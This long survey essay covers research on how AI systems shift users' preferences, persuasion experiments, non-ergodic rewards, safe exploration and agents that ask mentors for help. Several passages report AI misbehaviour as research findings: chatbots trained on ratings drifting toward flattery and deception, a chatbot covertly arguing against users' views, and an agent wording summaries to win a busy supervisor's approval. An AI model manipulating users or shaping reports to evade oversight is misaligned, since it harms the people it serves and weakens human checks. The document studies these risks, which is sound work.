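How much a firm can gain by changing people depends on how far it can move them. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as the largest average change it could cause in people's data:

$$P=\sup_{f}\ \frac1N\sum_{u=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{dist}(z(u),z_f(u))\big]$$

Here $z(u)$ is person $u$'s current data, and $z_f(u)$ is what those data would be if the firm deployed model $f$. The data could be the hours $u$ spends watching videos on a certain topic.

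This number limits how much the firm can gain by steering. Suppose the loss changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the data. If the firm ignores its influence and fits a model to data from one it has already deployed, its loss will be at most $4LP$ above that of the performatively optimal model. This is because any data the firm can bring about lies within $P$ of the current data, so any two possible outcomes are at most $2P$ apart. Judging a model on the wrong data therefore misstates its loss by at most $2LP$, and comparing two models doubles the possible error to $4LP$. With $L=1$ and $P=0.01$, steering can lower the loss by at most 0.04.

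Hardt and colleagues show that, in a simple market model, a firm's power is limited by how much better its service is than people's alternatives. This power is highest when the firm can tailor its decisions to each person. If two firms offer interchangeable services, neither has any power in equilibrium, but firms that collude can regain the power of a monopoly.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this kind of power for search engines in *An engine not a camera*. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results, and recorded about 57,000 clicks over five months, almost all on Google. The top result normally got 43% of clicks. Its share fell to 24% when it swapped places with the second result, and fell by 27 percentage points when it swapped with the third. On searches that displayed shopping boxes, the top result got 66%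 fewer clicks when it was moved down and had ads and boxes above it.

A search engine can rearrange a page in many other ways, so these effects are lower bounds on how much it can influence clicks. The participants were personal contacts of the researchers, but the European Commission had found a similar effect in British data for a drop of two places.

In every arrangement, whichever result came first got the most clicks. A search engine that ranked results by clicks alone would therefore tend to keep whatever order it started with. Relevance still mattered, since the usual top result got more clicks in first place than other results did when they were placed first. But people can click on a different link without changing their minds, so a system's ability to influence clicks is little evidence that it can change values.

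### Which preferences count

Suppose Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order fast food. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to show that "do what the user wants" can be ambiguous. The problem is worse if the assistant can influence what she wants. An assistant trained to maximize Alice's later satisfaction might do best by soothing her worries about her health, and she would end up truly satisfied.

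Reinforcement learning normally adds up rewards from a single, fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues let the function depend on the person's state of mind $v$, which includes everything that affects their judgments, such as values, beliefs and moods. The total reward over $H$ steps is then

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_v(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

where $s_t$ is the situation and $a_t$ is the system's action. The action can change the person's state of mind as well as the situation, so someone has to decide which $v$ to use at each step.

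In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. In his original state of mind, Bob values a day without them at 10 and a day with them at −100. One day of exposure turns him into a believer, who values a day without them at −100 and a day with them at 100. If the system stops, he goes back to his original views the next day. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and over three days their numbers lead to the following verdicts:

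| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Bob starts with his original views | Bob starts as a believer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's on each day | Show every day | Show every day |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end, applied to all days | Show every day | Show every day |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start, applied to all days | Never show | Show every day |
| Natural shifts | Bob's as it would have been each day without the system | Never show | Show on the first day only |
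| Constrained real-time | Bob's on each day, but the system may not alter how his views develop | Never show | Never show |
| Myopic | Bob's today, with no regard for later days | Never show | Show every day |
| Privileged | That of one state of mind the designer selects | Depends on the selection | Depends on the selection |
| ParetoUD | Every possible Bob's: none may be worse off than if the system did nothing | Never show | Never show |

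If Bob starts with his original views, the real-time objective gives a total of $-100+100+100=100$ for showing the theories every day and 30 for never showing them. The final-reward objective uses the believer's judgment for all three days, so showing them every day gives 300. Over one or two days, the real-time total favors never showing the theories, while the final-reward total favors showing them even on a single day. The constrained and ParetoUD objectives give the same result for Bob, but only ParetoUD would allow a change that every version of him welcomed.

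Common training methods resemble some of these objectives. Reinforcement learning on users' clicks is close to real-time reward, because clicks reflect their state of mind at the time. Learning a person's preferences once and then optimizing for them is close to initial reward. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of finished replies can resemble final reward, since a reply may affect the rater's judgment before they rate it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this helps explain flattery and deception in chatbots.

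Changing how far ahead a system plans doesn't reliably solve the problem. A long horizon gives the system time to gain from changing people. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple case with one permanent change of mind, the real-time objective will favor the change over a long enough period if the changed person would give higher average ratings than the original person ever could. A short horizon leaves out long-term harms, such as the loss of users' trust after clickbait has drawn their clicks.

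Most people would side with Bob's original self, but many would side with the later self in a mathematically identical case. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she dislikes now but will be glad of once she has more energy. Because the two cases are identical in this way, no formula based only on the rewards and how they change can favor both Bob's original self and Diana's later self.

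### A standard that moves

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses "performative target shift" to mean an AI system's influence on the preferences and values that people will later use to judge it. For example, widespread use of AI might gradually make people more willing to let AI systems act on their own.

Let $R(\pi;v)$ be the risk of policy $\pi$ by the standards of people with values $v$. A test before release estimates $R(\pi;v_0)$, where $v_0$ are people's values at the time. An audit a few years later estimates $R(\pi;v_\pi)$, where $v_\pi$ are their values after living with the system. The test doesn't bound $R(\pi;v_\pi)$, however many cases it includes. A good audit result also wouldn't show that people with the original values would have approved. Bob's daily rating rises from 10 to 100 once he is a believer, so a survey of user satisfaction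 would show a large improvement.

One reply is to keep using the preferences people had before the system influenced them. This protects Bob if he starts with his original views, but it keeps him a believer if he starts as one, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. Asking Bob again later wouldn't necessarily help, because as a believer he would ask for more of the same.

Satisfying a person's earlier preferences can also leave them worse off. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate being one. An assistant that served his initial ambition would keep pushing him to write, which would make him miserable.

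The natural-shifts objective avoids some of this by using the preferences people would have developed without the system. But it also gives up the chance for an AI tutor or therapist to help someone develop better preferences. And it requires estimating how people would have changed without AI, which becomes harder as more of them use it.

Others would appeal to the preferences people would endorse on reflection. In a 2004 proposal that Carroll and colleagues discuss, Eliezer Yudkowsky described these as what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. But nobody can put a person in that condition and ask what they want. Inferring these preferences from ordinary behavior requires assumptions about which choices were mistakes, and the behavior alone can't establish which assumptions are right.

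A practical substitute is to observe what people conclude after careful discussion. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares how opinions change after conversations with language models to how they changed in earlier deliberative polls, in which ordinary citizens discuss an issue at length. If a chatbot moves people in the same direction as deliberation does, its influence is easier to defend, though this assumes the polls were a good guide.

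A third reply, proposed by Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling in 2025, is that AI should follow principles produced by a fair process. Großmann considers this more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but objects that it moves the problem to defining a fair process. I think that is still progress, because people can agree on a process before they use a system, and the process can restrict how the system may influence them. But if AI assistants are already in wide use, they may have influenced the people who design the process.

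ParetoUD does not require choosing between a person's earlier and later selves, but often the only policy that satisfies it is inaction, as with both Bob and Diana. Carroll and colleagues suspect that no objective is best in every case. They take some comfort that people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of what is optimal.

### How much assistants change people's views

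These concerns matter more if assistants change what people think, and in short experiments they often do, especially when told to. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) studied British adults who discussed political issues with models instructed to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and were more persuasive than a static message, by 41% with GPT-4o and 52% with GPT-4.5. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained.

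Models can also shift opinions without being told to persuade. In the voice conversations of *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a model without such instructions moved opinions by 0.37 points relative to a control group. The two versions told to persuade moved them by 0.38 points in one direction and 0.96 in the other. In *DeliberationBench*, which covers 4,088 conversations with six models, about 44% of participants said the conversation had changed their views.

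The six models had very similar effects. If that is true more widely, switching to a competitor would do little to protect users from a shared influence. The effects of different assistants would also add up across a population instead of canceling out.

Other experiments found less influence. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), 266 people debated controversial topics with a language model or read its fixed statements, and their reported opinions hardly changed. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), with 336 participants, found significant influence from chatbots that framed their arguments in terms of political values. People with moderate views seemed easier to convince, while some with more extreme views became more entrenched. That pattern comes from an exploratory reading of the conversations, so it needs replication.

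The best evidence about everyday use comes from a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). The researchers recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot platform they had built. For eight weeks, some participants used an ordinary chatbot, while others used one instructed to argue covertly against their position on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

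If opinions follow a bell curve and the public is evenly divided, a uniform shift of 0.034 standard deviations would turn a 50% share into about 51.4%, while a shift of 0.36 would turn it into 64%. The smaller change could decide a close referendum, but it is far from transforming people's values. I give this result more weight than the short experiments because people used the chatbot for their own purposes over several weeks. But it covers only one political issue, and a chatbot that had to avoid suspicion could raise that issue only occasionally. An assistant that someone consults for years about health, work and relationships might have more influence.

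There is less evidence on whether assistants narrow people's range of views. Wei and colleagues cite research finding that AI assistance makes the content people create less diverse. Krueger and colleagues review older studies of search engines and social media, which had mixed results. One found that a recommender's suggestions became narrower over time. Another, of 50,000 American internet users, found that social media and search engines exposed people to more opposing views but were also associated with greater ideological distance between users.

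The evidence for lock-in through repeated retraining still comes from theory and simulation. The persuasion experiments measured how people respond to a model, but did not retrain the model on data from the people it had changed. The small effect in the field experiment suggests that feedback through political opinions is weak, which makes lock-in by that route less likely. But in the model that Wei and colleagues analyze, repeated selection amplifies even a slight preference when training uses only outputs that users chose. Assistants' outputs could therefore become much narrower even if people's opinions hardly change.

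## Errors that cannot be undone

A single action can do lasting harm, whereas drifting preferences and locked-in markets do harm over many rounds. If an office agent emails a customer list to a stranger, careful emails afterward won't bring the list back. Such errors don't average out over time, and when one can end a deployment, the average over many deployments may not describe any single deployment.

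### A fast route and a favorable bet

Baumann and colleagues give the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery, minus one point for each time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but crosses a crowd, where there is a 1% chance on each trip that somebody destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average ($0.99\times90$) and the safe route earns 80, so a designer who looks at one trip at a time will choose the direct route. The robot has a $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37, chance of surviving 100 trips on the direct route.

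The average per trip is misleading because it assumes that every trip starts with a working robot. Over 100 trips, the expected total is about 5,649 points for the direct route and 8,000 for the safe one. The designer can therefore partly fix the problem by maximizing expected reward over many trips instead of one. But a robot that maximizes its expected total over exactly 100 trips takes the safe route 89 times and then the direct route for the last 11, when breaking down would lose it few future points. And if each trip counts for 10% less than the one before, a common kind of discounting in reinforcement learning, the direct route has the higher expected total even over an unlimited number of trips.

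In their other example, looking further ahead doesn't help at all. A player starts with 100 points and tosses a fair coin in each round. Heads multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average of these factors is 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5% a round, and a player who maximizes expected wealth should stake everything every time. But a head and a tail together multiply wealth by only 0.9. After 100 rounds, the mean and the median have changed by the factors

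$$1.05^{100}\approx131.5\qquad\text{and}\qquad(1.5\times0.6)^{50}\approx0.005$$

After 100 rounds, players have a mean of about 13,150 points and a median of half a point. Only 14% have more points than they started with, and after 1,000 rounds only about one in 7,000 does. More than half of the mean after 100 rounds comes from the roughly one in 62,000 players who tossed at least 71 heads.

A company that ran millions of independent players and pooled their winnings would collect close to the mean. A company with a single player would probably be ruined, and so would one whose million players all bet on the same coin. Copies of one AI model may be like the players who share a coin, since they can all make the same mistake at once.

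### Ergodic decisions and ergodic rewards

Reinforcement learning usually describes the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Baumann and colleagues call such a process ergodic if every fixed policy leads to a single group of states that the agent keeps revisiting, wherever it starts. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) uses a weaker definition, in which the agent can get from any state to any other by following some policy. A robot that can drive between two towns, or stay in either, meets the weaker definition but not the stricter one, because a policy of staying put keeps it in whichever town it started in. The delivery robot meets neither definition, because nothing it does can repair it once it is damaged.

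A reward process is ergodic if the time average of the rewards equals their ensemble average. This is a property of the rewards under a particular policy, so it can differ from ergodicity of the states. For example, if every state gives the same reward, the rewards are ergodic even if the agent can get trapped.

The gamble has the opposite combination. The player faces the same bet in every round, so a single state can describe the decision process, which makes it trivially ergodic. The rewards are non-ergodic because they depend on how much the player has already won. Baumann and colleagues prove that an ergodic process can't have non-ergodic rewards when there are finitely many states, each reward depends only on the latest action and change of state, and the policy meets mild conditions. Adding wealth to the state would meet the requirement about rewards, but wealth has no limit and never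 settles into a stable distribution.

Even when the two averages agree in the long run, the result may be terrible. For the robot on the direct route, as for the light bulb that nobody replaces, both long-run averages are zero.

### Training for growth

The player can avoid ruin by staking only a fraction $F$ of their wealth. Wealth grows by multiplication, so its typical growth per round is the average change in its logarithm:

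$$\tfrac12\ln(1+0.5F)+\tfrac12\ln(1-0.4F)$$

Median wealth grows fastest, by about 0.6% a round, when the fraction staked is $F=0.25$. It shrinks if the stake is more than half. After 100 rounds of staking a quarter, median wealth has grown by a factor of 1.86. Mean wealth has grown by a factor of only 3.5, compared with 131.5 from staking everything.

In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) tested whether a standard reinforcement learning algorithm would find a sensible stake. They trained one agent on changes in wealth and another on changes in the logarithm of wealth, then ran each agent 100 times. Each run started from 100 points and lasted 1,000 rounds.

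| Training reward | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in the logarithm of wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |

Over a million runs instead of 100, the first agent's mean rose to about 48,010. The agent had therefore learned to do well by the standard of its training, but what it learned ruined most individual runs. The second agent did far better in a typical run, although a constant stake of one quarter would have produced a median of about 50,000.

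In most environments nobody knows in advance that the logarithm is the right transformation. The researchers therefore estimate one from data, by measuring how the variance $v(u)$ of the reward depends on the total $u$ collected so far and then rescaling the total to make the variance constant:

$$h(x)=\int^x\frac{du}{\sqrt{v(u)}}$$

In the gamble, the typical size of a win or loss is proportional to wealth, so $v(u)$ is proportional to $u^2$ and $h$ is the logarithm. An agent trained with the estimated transformation also learned to win the gamble, and the method improved results on two standard control tasks.

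*Beyond expected value* (Sheng and Baumann, 2025) keeps the usual objective but adds a term for long-run growth. Growth is estimated from several consecutive rewards with a modified geometric mean that can handle negative numbers. In a simulated lunar landing, every weight tried for the new term gave better results than ordinary training, and most did in a task of balancing a pole on a cart. The median and the mean improved in both tasks. But the theory assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover a robot that can be destroyed.

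A third approach makes the agent face the same choice many times within one training episode and learn from the final result. Suppose the agent can either take the gamble or leave its wealth unchanged, and the chance of tails varies. An agent that maximizes expected wealth gambles whenever that chance is below 56%, while one that maximizes long-run growth gambles only when it is below 44%. Training on repeated choices moved agents' thresholds from roughly 56% toward 44%.

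Researchers have tried all three methods only in fairly simple environments. Baumann and colleagues also note that there is still no good measure of how non-ergodic a task is, so a developer can't easily tell when these methods are necessary.

### The economists' objection

Economists have had a way to handle the gamble since 1738, when Daniel Bernoulli proposed that people judge a bet by the expected utility of the money rather than the expected amount. A player whose utility is the logarithm of wealth will also stake a quarter. The physicist Ole Peters and others have nevertheless argued since 2011 that economists should replace expected values with time averages wherever the two differ, a program known as ergodicity economics.

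In *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) object that expected utility theory never assumed ergodicity, because it is a theory of single choices. They also think the program puts too much weight on long-run growth and neglects individual preferences. In one example, a person chooses between a certain large loss and an almost certain gain with a negligible chance of an even larger loss. Maximizing long-run growth means taking the certain loss, which is a poor decision for someone who will make the choice only once.

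Supporters reply that time averages explain why a particular utility function is appropriate, while standard theory treats the choice as a matter of taste. In a related exchange, Matthew Ford and John Kay argued that the time-average approach works only where no measurable uncertainty remains. In *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"* (2023), Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues answered that uncertainty is large in the cases the approach covers. They also pointed to laboratory experiments in which its predictions differ from those of expected utility theory and did well, but the reply did not persuade Ford and Kay.

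Much of this dispute is about how people make decisions, which matters less to someone designing an agent. Both sides could train the player on logarithms. For the robot, the economists' approach is more flexible. If the designer sets a penalty of more than 910 points for losing the robot, even the average for a single trip favors the safe route. But an infinite time average would favor the safe route even if the chance of destruction were one in a billion, which is absurd for a robot that will wear out in five years.

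However, both approaches require the agent to know about the crowd. An agent in an unfamiliar environment doesn't know which actions are fatal, and a better utility function won't give it that knowledge.

### Learning by trying everything

In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed treating low-stakes alignment as a separate problem. Stakes are low if no small group of decisions matters much, so that people care only about a system's average behavior over a long period. Developers can then deal with a changing world by collecting feedback and retraining. The learner described earlier, which makes one mistake in each new era and about 20 in a million steps, would be excellent in a low-stakes setting, but any one of those mistakes could cause irreversible harm if the stakes were high.

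Standard regret guarantees mostly apply to the low-stakes setting, because the learner discovers which actions are good by trying them. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One of two actions leads to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward, and the agent cannot tell which is which. If it never tries an action, it may miss the high reward, but if it tries the wrong one, it loses reward at every later step and its regret grows in proportion to time.

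Most theorems exclude this problem by assumption. Some assume that the agent is reset at the end of each episode, and others that it can always get back to every state. A less obvious way to exclude the problem is to define regret by comparing the agent only with what it could still have earned from the states it reached. By that definition, an agent incurs no regret while it is trapped in a state where all actions are equally bad. Other researchers give the agent a list of the fatal actions, or a policy that they know is safe.

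### Exploring with a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel let the agent explore on the condition that it can probably return. A careful skier does something similar by avoiding slopes that lead into a valley with no lift. Suppose the agent starts at home and explores with policy $\pi_o$ until someone recalls it at an unknown time $\tau$, when it is in state $S_\tau$. The exploration policy is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ for which

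$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Pr(\text{the agent gets home from }S_\tau\text{ using }\pi_r)\big]\ge\delta$$

The expectation covers both chance and the agent's uncertainty about how the world works.

The condition applies to whole policies because a list of safe states would not account for repeated risks. Crossing a weak bridge once may be an acceptable risk even if crossing it a hundred times is not. The same return policy must also work in enough of the worlds that the agent considers possible. If the agent knows that exactly one of two paths leads home but not which one, it may still get lost even though a way back exists.

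Deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method always works. Moldovan and Abbeel instead calculate a lower bound on the chance of return by planning with the average of the possible worlds and subtracting a penalty wherever the agent is uncertain. The resulting policies meet the safety condition but may explore less than they safely could.

In a test of the method, a simulated rover explored a two-kilometer by one-kilometer area of Mars. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater and never get out. An ordinary exploration algorithm soon trapped it in one. When the method required a 98% probability of being able to return, the rover learned 2.4 times as much about the terrain as it did with the ordinary algorithm, measured by the reduction in its uncertainty. With a required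 probability of 70%, it learned 11 times as much. A safety requirement can therefore increase learning, because a rover that gets trapped can't explore new terrain.

The method depends on the agent having reasonable beliefs about places it hasn't visited. The rover could see slopes from a distance, but a software agent may have no warning that a command will delete a database. The algorithm also makes a new plan after every step and treats its current position as home, so the agent can take a permitted 2% risk repeatedly. Being able to return also doesn't undo harm done along the way, such as a robot running over a dog.

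### Average danger and total danger

An agent can learn about fatal actions without trying them if somebody else already knows about them. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do, as an AI doctor might ask a human one. Let $\mu_t$ be the probability that the agent avoids catastrophe at step $t$, given that it has avoided one so far. Its chance of getting through all $T$ steps is

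$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t$$

The agent never observes these probabilities. It only learns what the mentor would do in the situations it asks about.

This product can be close to zero even when the average danger is low. Suppose the danger at each step of a $T$-step run is $1/\sqrt T$. That is 1% in a run of 10,000 steps and 0.1% in a run of a million, so the average danger approaches zero as runs get longer. But the dangers add up to 100 in the shorter run and 1,000 in the longer one, and a catastrophe is practically certain in both. The standard goal in learning theory is regret that grows more slowly than $T$, which makes only the average small. Plaut and colleagues want the total extra chance of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, to approach zero as the planned run gets longer.

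They first prove that access to a mentor doesn't guarantee this. Suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe, and the other carries a danger that rises from zero at the section's edges to 1 in 20,000 in its middle. Knowing which action is safe in one section doesn't help identify the safe action in any other.

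An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps must guess in at least nine-tenths of the sections. If it guesses wrong in half of those, its chance of catastrophe averages about 1 in 90,000 per step, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run is only about 1 in 77,000. The mentor would have been certain to avoid it. In the general proof, the number of sections grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of steps, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches zero.

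### Asking in unfamiliar situations

The agent can succeed if the mentor's behavior follows a pattern simple enough to learn. The 2024 paper proves this for avoiding catastrophe, and the 2025 paper extends it to earning high reward. In the later paper, regret is the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when both start in the same state and each then follows its own trajectory. If the agent enters Hell while its mentor enters Heaven, its regret therefore grows at every later step.

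The mentor must follow a fixed policy $\pi^m$, which belongs to a family that the agent knows and could learn if no error were permanent. The agent must see the whole state, and the mentor must answer before the agent acts. The most distinctive assumption is local generalization, which means that advice for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

$$\big|\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s'))\big|\le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

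For example, if a doctor says how to treat a patient with a 3-millimeter spot on an X-ray, the same treatment should be about as safe for a 3.1-millimeter spot. If the risk jumps at 3 millimeters, the measure of distance has to place the two cases far apart. The agent doesn't need to know $L$, but it must be able to tell how far its current situation is from those it has asked about.

At each step, the agent uses its current estimate of the mentor's policy to choose a candidate action. It then checks whether the mentor has chosen that action in an earlier situation within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the current one. If so, the agent takes the action. If not, it asks the mentor and follows the answer. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its estimate. On the infinite ladder described earlier, the forecaster's unavoidable errors came when the climber reached a new rung. This kind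 of agent could recognize the new rung as unfamiliar and ask for help.

The proof limits both the number of mistakes and the harm each one can do. When the agent acts without asking, the mentor has already chosen the same action in a situation at most $\varepsilon$ away, so a mistake adds a danger of at most $L\varepsilon$. Ordinary learning theory limits the expected number of mistakes to some number $R$, so the total added danger is at most $L\varepsilon R$. Reducing $\varepsilon$ makes mistakes safer but requires more questions, because it takes roughly $\varepsilon^{-n}$ examples to cover a space in which $n$ numbers describe each situation. Plaut and colleagues choose $\varepsilon=T^{-1/(n+1)}$, and apart from constants and a logarithm this gives

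$$\text{added danger}\lesssim T^{-\frac{1}{2n+2}},\qquad \text{questions}\lesssim T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

The danger approaches zero, and the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps.

To extend the result from safety to reward, they apply the same argument to the chance that a mistake sends the agent somewhere the mentor's action would not have. If these chances add up to $D$ over the whole run, the agent loses at most about $TD$ in reward by ending up in worse states. It also loses some reward directly from its few mistaken actions. Since $D$ approaches zero as $T$ grows, regret grows more slowly than $T$, even though the agent starts with no knowledge of the environment and learns without resets.

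The rates are too slow to be practical. If one number describes each situation, the formula for questions gives about 3% of steps in a run of a million. With ten numbers it gives 53%, and reducing that to 10% would take a run of $10^{22}$ steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm isn't ready for use. They suggest that starting the agent with recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

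### Pessimistic and delegative agents

Earlier agents of this kind reasoned about explicit hypotheses instead of distances. In 2020 Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proposed a pessimistic agent, which considers a set of plausible models of the world and chooses the policy that does best in the worst of them. If the agent is pessimistic enough and the set includes the true model, it will probably never cause a kind of event that has not happened before, even if its designers didn't think to forbid it. It defers to a mentor less and less often, and its expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's. But according to the 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues, reward guarantees of this type measure the agent's performance only from the situation it is already in, so they leave out the losses caused by earlier errors.

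Vanessa Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, from 2019, does count those costs. It also requires less of the mentor, who only has to avoid fatal actions and have some chance of taking the best one. The agent can then learn to outperform the mentor, which the theorem by Plaut and colleagues doesn't guarantee. But Kosoy assumes finitely many states and hypotheses, and the bound on regret grows in proportion to the number of states. Given enough time, such an agent could ask about every state, but an agent that reads emails may never see exactly the same state twice.

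### Help-seeking in CoinRun

All of these agents have to recognize when they need help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, using CoinRun, the game in which agents learned to run to the right instead of getting the coin. They trained one agent with the coin always at the right end and a second with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with the coin placed randomly and could ask the second which move to make next.

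The researchers first had the agent ask whenever it was unsure which action to take. All five measures of uncertainty they tried worked better than never asking. But the agent rarely asked when it met the coin. It mostly asked after running past it and reaching the far wall, where the level failed to end as usual. In a game this delay only loses some points, but asking after a fatal error is useless.

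They then used a separate program to detect unusual observations. This worked better, but still no better than asking at random moments, which clearly beat the methods based on uncertainty. Asking at random helps because some questions come early in the level, before the agent has made its mistake.

To find out how much better the agent could do, the researchers trained two more programs, on the test levels themselves, to decide when to ask. Both did far better than all the other methods. The one given the game's images asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The one given only the first agent's internal representation asked more often when the coin was absent, and mostly near ledges. The researchers infer that the first agent had never learned to represent the coin, since it could earn its training reward without doing so.

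This is a serious problem for the theorem, which assumes an accurate measure of distance. An agent that doesn't represent coins treats a level with the coin in the middle as familiar. The experiment used a small agent in one game, and current language models represent far more of their input. But the problem could remain for any detail that a model had no need to represent during training.

### When the mentor is wrong, slow or influenced

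The theorem guarantees that the agent will be nearly as safe as its mentor. A mentor with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step would probably cause one within 10,000 steps, and an agent with the same risk would still satisfy the theorem. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to deploy the system if no reliably safe mentor exists.

The main theorem requires some policy in the known family to predict all of the mentor's answers, so it doesn't cover an inconsistent mentor, such as a doctor whose advice about identical patients changes when the doctor is tired. Without this requirement, the usual bounds on the number of mistakes are too weak for the last step of the proof.

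The theorem also assumes that the environment does not change while the agent waits for an answer. Moldovan and Abbeel note that communication between Earth and a Mars rover is delayed by 16.6 minutes, in which the rover could drive about 20 meters. A rover can stop and wait, but a helicopter in a spin cannot. For software agents, the number of questions may be a greater obstacle than the delay. An agent that takes a million steps a day and asks for help on 3% of them asks 30,000 questions, but a mentor who answers one a minute for eight hours can answer only 480. Tired or rushed mentors would make more errors, which the agent would learn to copy.

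Finally, the theorem requires the mentor's policy to stay the same whatever the agent does. Its mentor responds to the true state, but a busy supervisor may see only the agent's summary. The agent's wording can then affect the answer, and training that rewards approval would favor summaries that get approved. A supervisor may also stop checking an agent that has been right a thousand times. In either case, the mentor's answers depend on the agent, much as a bank's data depend on its lending rule. The agent could then have no regret relative to its mentor while doing things that the same person would have refused at the start.

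## Deployment among other agents that adapt

A supervisor who stops checking an agent because it has been reliable has adapted to it. Competitors, regulators and other AI systems also adapt, each according to what it stands to gain and how the others react. The distribution map $\mathcal D(\theta)$ gives only the combined result, so determining which reactions will last requires a model with several decision-makers.

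### From a decision process to a game

In a Markov decision process, the chance $p(s'\mid s,a)$ that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$ is the same whichever policy the agent follows. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* argues that deployment turns this process into a Markov game, in which several actors choose actions and each has its own reward. Let $b$ be the combination of actions the others take, and let $\sigma_\pi(b\mid s)$ be the chance that they take it once policy $\pi$ is in use. For the deployed agent, the world then behaves according to

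$$p_\pi(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b \sigma_\pi(b\mid s)\,p(s'\mid s,a,b)$$

The underlying rules $p(s'\mid s,a,b)$ can stay exactly as they were. The left side changes because other actors have changed what they do.

The paper defines endogenous non-stationarity as a change in the transition probabilities or the reward that occurs because other actors adapt to a deployed policy. The train-test-deploy gap is the resulting systematic difference between the policy's performance on historical data and on the data these reactions generate.

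People, institutions and algorithms can all change the environment in which a system is deployed. Pilots who rely heavily on autopilot can lose flying skills, so the autopilot then assists less capable pilots. Financial regulators have repeatedly changed their rules in response to algorithmic trading. On an electricity grid, many automated devices can react to the same price signal at once and destabilize the supply.

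### When exploiting a pattern erases it

In a hypothetical example from the same paper, competing restaurant-booking systems learn to make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and on a Friday night hundreds of people can't get a table even though some tables are empty. The paper calls such optimization self-undermining because the more aggressively a system exploits past regularities, the faster other actors adapt and erase them.

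Let $\theta$ measure how aggressively the system exploits a pattern, and let $\pi_j$ be the policy of another actor $j$. The effect of a small increase in $\theta$ on performance in deployment is

$$\frac{dJ_{\text{deploy}}}{d\theta}=\underbrace{\frac{\partial J_{\text{deploy}}}{\partial\theta}}_{\text{direct gain}}+\underbrace{\sum_j\frac{\partial J_{\text{deploy}}}{\partial\pi_j}\,\frac{d\pi_j}{d\theta}}_{\text{effect of others' responses}}$$

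Suppose that, in old records, each extra reservation raises a customer's chance of getting a table by 10 percentage points. If overbooking now reduces that chance by 4 points per extra reservation, making extra reservations still helps. If it reduces the chance by 15 points, each extra reservation leaves the customer 5 points worse off, even though the old records show a gain.

The claim holds only under conditions listed in the paper's appendix. Other agents must respond optimally and smoothly, and their response must be large enough. It must also harm the deployer, since a large response in the opposite direction would raise performance. Under these conditions, the conclusion follows almost by arithmetic. How strongly people and institutions actually respond remains an open question.

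Other agents sometimes adapt in ways that benefit the deployer. Pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level without explicit communication. Each seller earns more because the other has adapted, but customers pay higher prices, and a company that monitored only its own profits would not detect this harm.

One objection is that a developer could predict the reactions and train for them. The paper's response is that there are too many possible joint reactions to model, that others will react to the prediction itself, and that nobody has data on a new system at full scale. The second reason is weak on its own, because a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it. The third is harder to answer, because a reaction to something new may have no precedent in past data.

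### Two lasting states

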